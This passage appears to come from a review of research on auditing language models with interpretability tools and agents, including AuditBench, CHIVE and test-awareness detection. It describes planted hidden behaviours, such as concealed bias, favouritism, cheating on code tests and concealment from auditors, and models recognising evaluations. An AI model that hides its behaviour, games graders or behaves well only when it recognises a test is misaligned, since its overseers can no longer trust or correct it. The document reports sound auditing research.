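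On one group of easier models, the agent found the hidden opposition to AI regulation by chatting in only one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight. The features it saw concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which prompted it to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. It succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the prompt-generating tools.

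Tools for reading the target's internals did not help the agent detect another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had the target write users' messages from generated prompts, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the target's training.

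On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, so even the best prompt-generating tools helped little against a model trained well to conceal its behaviour.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence of a hidden behaviour without making the auditing agent more likely to identify it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the gap, they ran each tool without the agent, had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the behaviour, and compared these results with the agent's success rate. The judge had to know the right answer, which makes clues easier to recognise, so part of the gap may come from how they measured it.

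The researchers give three reasons for the gap. Agents used good tools too little, often calling them only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text continuation, agents never used it. When agents could set the first words of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The prompt-generating versions solved much of this by trying many inputs automatically.

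Agents also followed false leads from their tools. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the agent then wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. As a result, they missed behaviours that an agent with no extra tool would have found.

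Agents sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when they had good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained one model to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave agents a useful clue, a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for that kind of cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

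Low use cannot explain every failure. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) supplied the tool output themselves, so the agent did not have to decide whether to call a tool. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. The agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict others.

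When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it for reasons worked at least as well as using any tool that reads its internals. When it gave no explanation or a false one, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a tool that traces the model's calculation gave no reliable benefit. Gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients showed which facts affected the decision, while most of the other outputs mainly showed which facts were in the input.

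All these results depend on how researchers made the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, making a model easier to audit than one whose faults arose naturally. Careless training, however, can make a test model harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that the logit lens revealed planted behaviours better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models. AuditBench may therefore overstate how well some tools work and understate how well others do. Its agent was also a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

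### Predicting the effect of a change in the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied oddities that language models already had instead of planted behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt and collects new answers to find out what caused the behaviour.

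In one case, a user asked the model Gemma to explain code containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because it relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 answers.

Such experiments supply questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues showed a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also call a tool that reads the model's internals up to five times, but none could run the edit. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 points or less.

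The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each figure is the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
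| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's significantly worse. The researchers also tried different numbers of tool calls, a second target model and an automated overnight search for better instructions, but found no improvement.

The agents did respond to the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude changed its answer on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, mostly to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

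The tools' outputs usually named both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two, so the agent had to guess the causal link. In 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the link in only three (0.6 per cent). It gave weaker hints more often, but these mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the conversation.

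One case shows how this could mislead an agent. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's text repeatedly mentioned examples of famous streamers. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

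Karvonen and colleagues think similar tools did better in earlier games because the behaviours in those games were planted rather than natural. A planted behaviour, such as keeping a secret word, is trained into a model and can show up as an active concept that nobody has mentioned in the conversation, which an auditor can look for. The cause of a natural oddity is often in the prompt, where the agent can read it without a tool.

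### Why Anthropic still uses the tools

Anthropic, where three of the four researchers worked, uses these tools when it assesses new models. Karvonen and colleagues defend the practice mainly by arguing that no other method provides evidence about internal states. Predicting an edit's effect is only a substitute for auditing, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Auditors examine internal activity when they can't check the answer this way, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

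There is some evidence that interpretability tools can help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. In tests of whether a Claude model would take destructive actions while writing code, natural-language autoencoders showed signs that the model had recognised a test 16 per cent of the time, although its answers never mentioned this. The rate was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed at the same level in every test. These comparisons suggest that the tool detects something real, but the percentages do not measure how sure the model was.

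Karvonen and colleagues add that their test covered mostly simple mistakes and odd choices. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly internally. Auditors can also focus on the most striking outputs, which may be more informative than average. But they admit that failure on simple, checkable behaviour is not encouraging for harder cases, and they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

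Reports on new models often say what a model believed without directly claiming that the belief caused its behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that such statements usually imply that it did. If a tool suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a restriction, that is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction without that belief. Most of these reports also don't compare the tool's findings with those of someone who read only the conversation, the kind of baseline that the fraud experiments showed to be necessary.

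People often defend unreliable tools as a source of hypotheses that auditors can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour. In one, a Claude model had answered English questions in Russian because of faulty training data. The researchers described only the behaviour to two older models and asked for likely causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that thinking of a plausible cause is often easier than finding out whether it is right.

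The test covered only behaviours whose causes could be isolated by editing the prompt, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done. All three tools read activations, so a tool that traced the calculation step by step might show the missing causal link. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, calls it an open challenge to design such tools so that agents clearly benefit.

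### How far agents resemble human users

These failures resemble those of human users. The agents left useful tools unused, much as chatbot users leave sources unopened, and followed false leads from tools that seemed informative. They also saw clues without working out their meaning, like the data scientists who missed most of the planted faults in the census data.

People and agents may neglect these tools for different reasons. People often skip an explanation to save effort, but the auditing agent had no backlog of patients or payments to get through, and its limit of 25,000 tokens excluded the text that tools returned. An explanation that is quicker to read might therefore help a doctor but do little for an agent that doesn't call the tool that produces it. Running the tool automatically on many prompts worked much better.

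Agents and people can both settle on an idea too early, but this is easier to correct in agents. A hospital could not have dozens of doctors independently examine every patient, but Anthropic roughly tripled its agent's success rate by pooling many separate investigations.

Agents also fail in ways that people usually don't, such as losing track of what they have done during a long investigation. Anthropic says this limits what results from agents can show about which tools would help human auditors. A tool that doesn't help an agent may still be useful to a skilled researcher, and the human teams with more than ordinary access won the 2025 game.

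In *Automating interpretability with agents*, however, human experts scored lower than automated methods at explaining what features of a sparse autoencoder represented. The experts' explanations scored 58 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for an agent's and 84 per cent for a simpler automated method's. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scoring method accounts for part of the gap, so the result does not show that experts understand the features less well.

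The agent's biggest advantage is that it is trying to learn about the model, so it can test an idea by changing the prompt and running the model again. In CHIVE, a full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about one or two dollars. A doctor could also rerun a diagnostic model with one symptom removed, but this would help her less because she is trying to learn about the patient.
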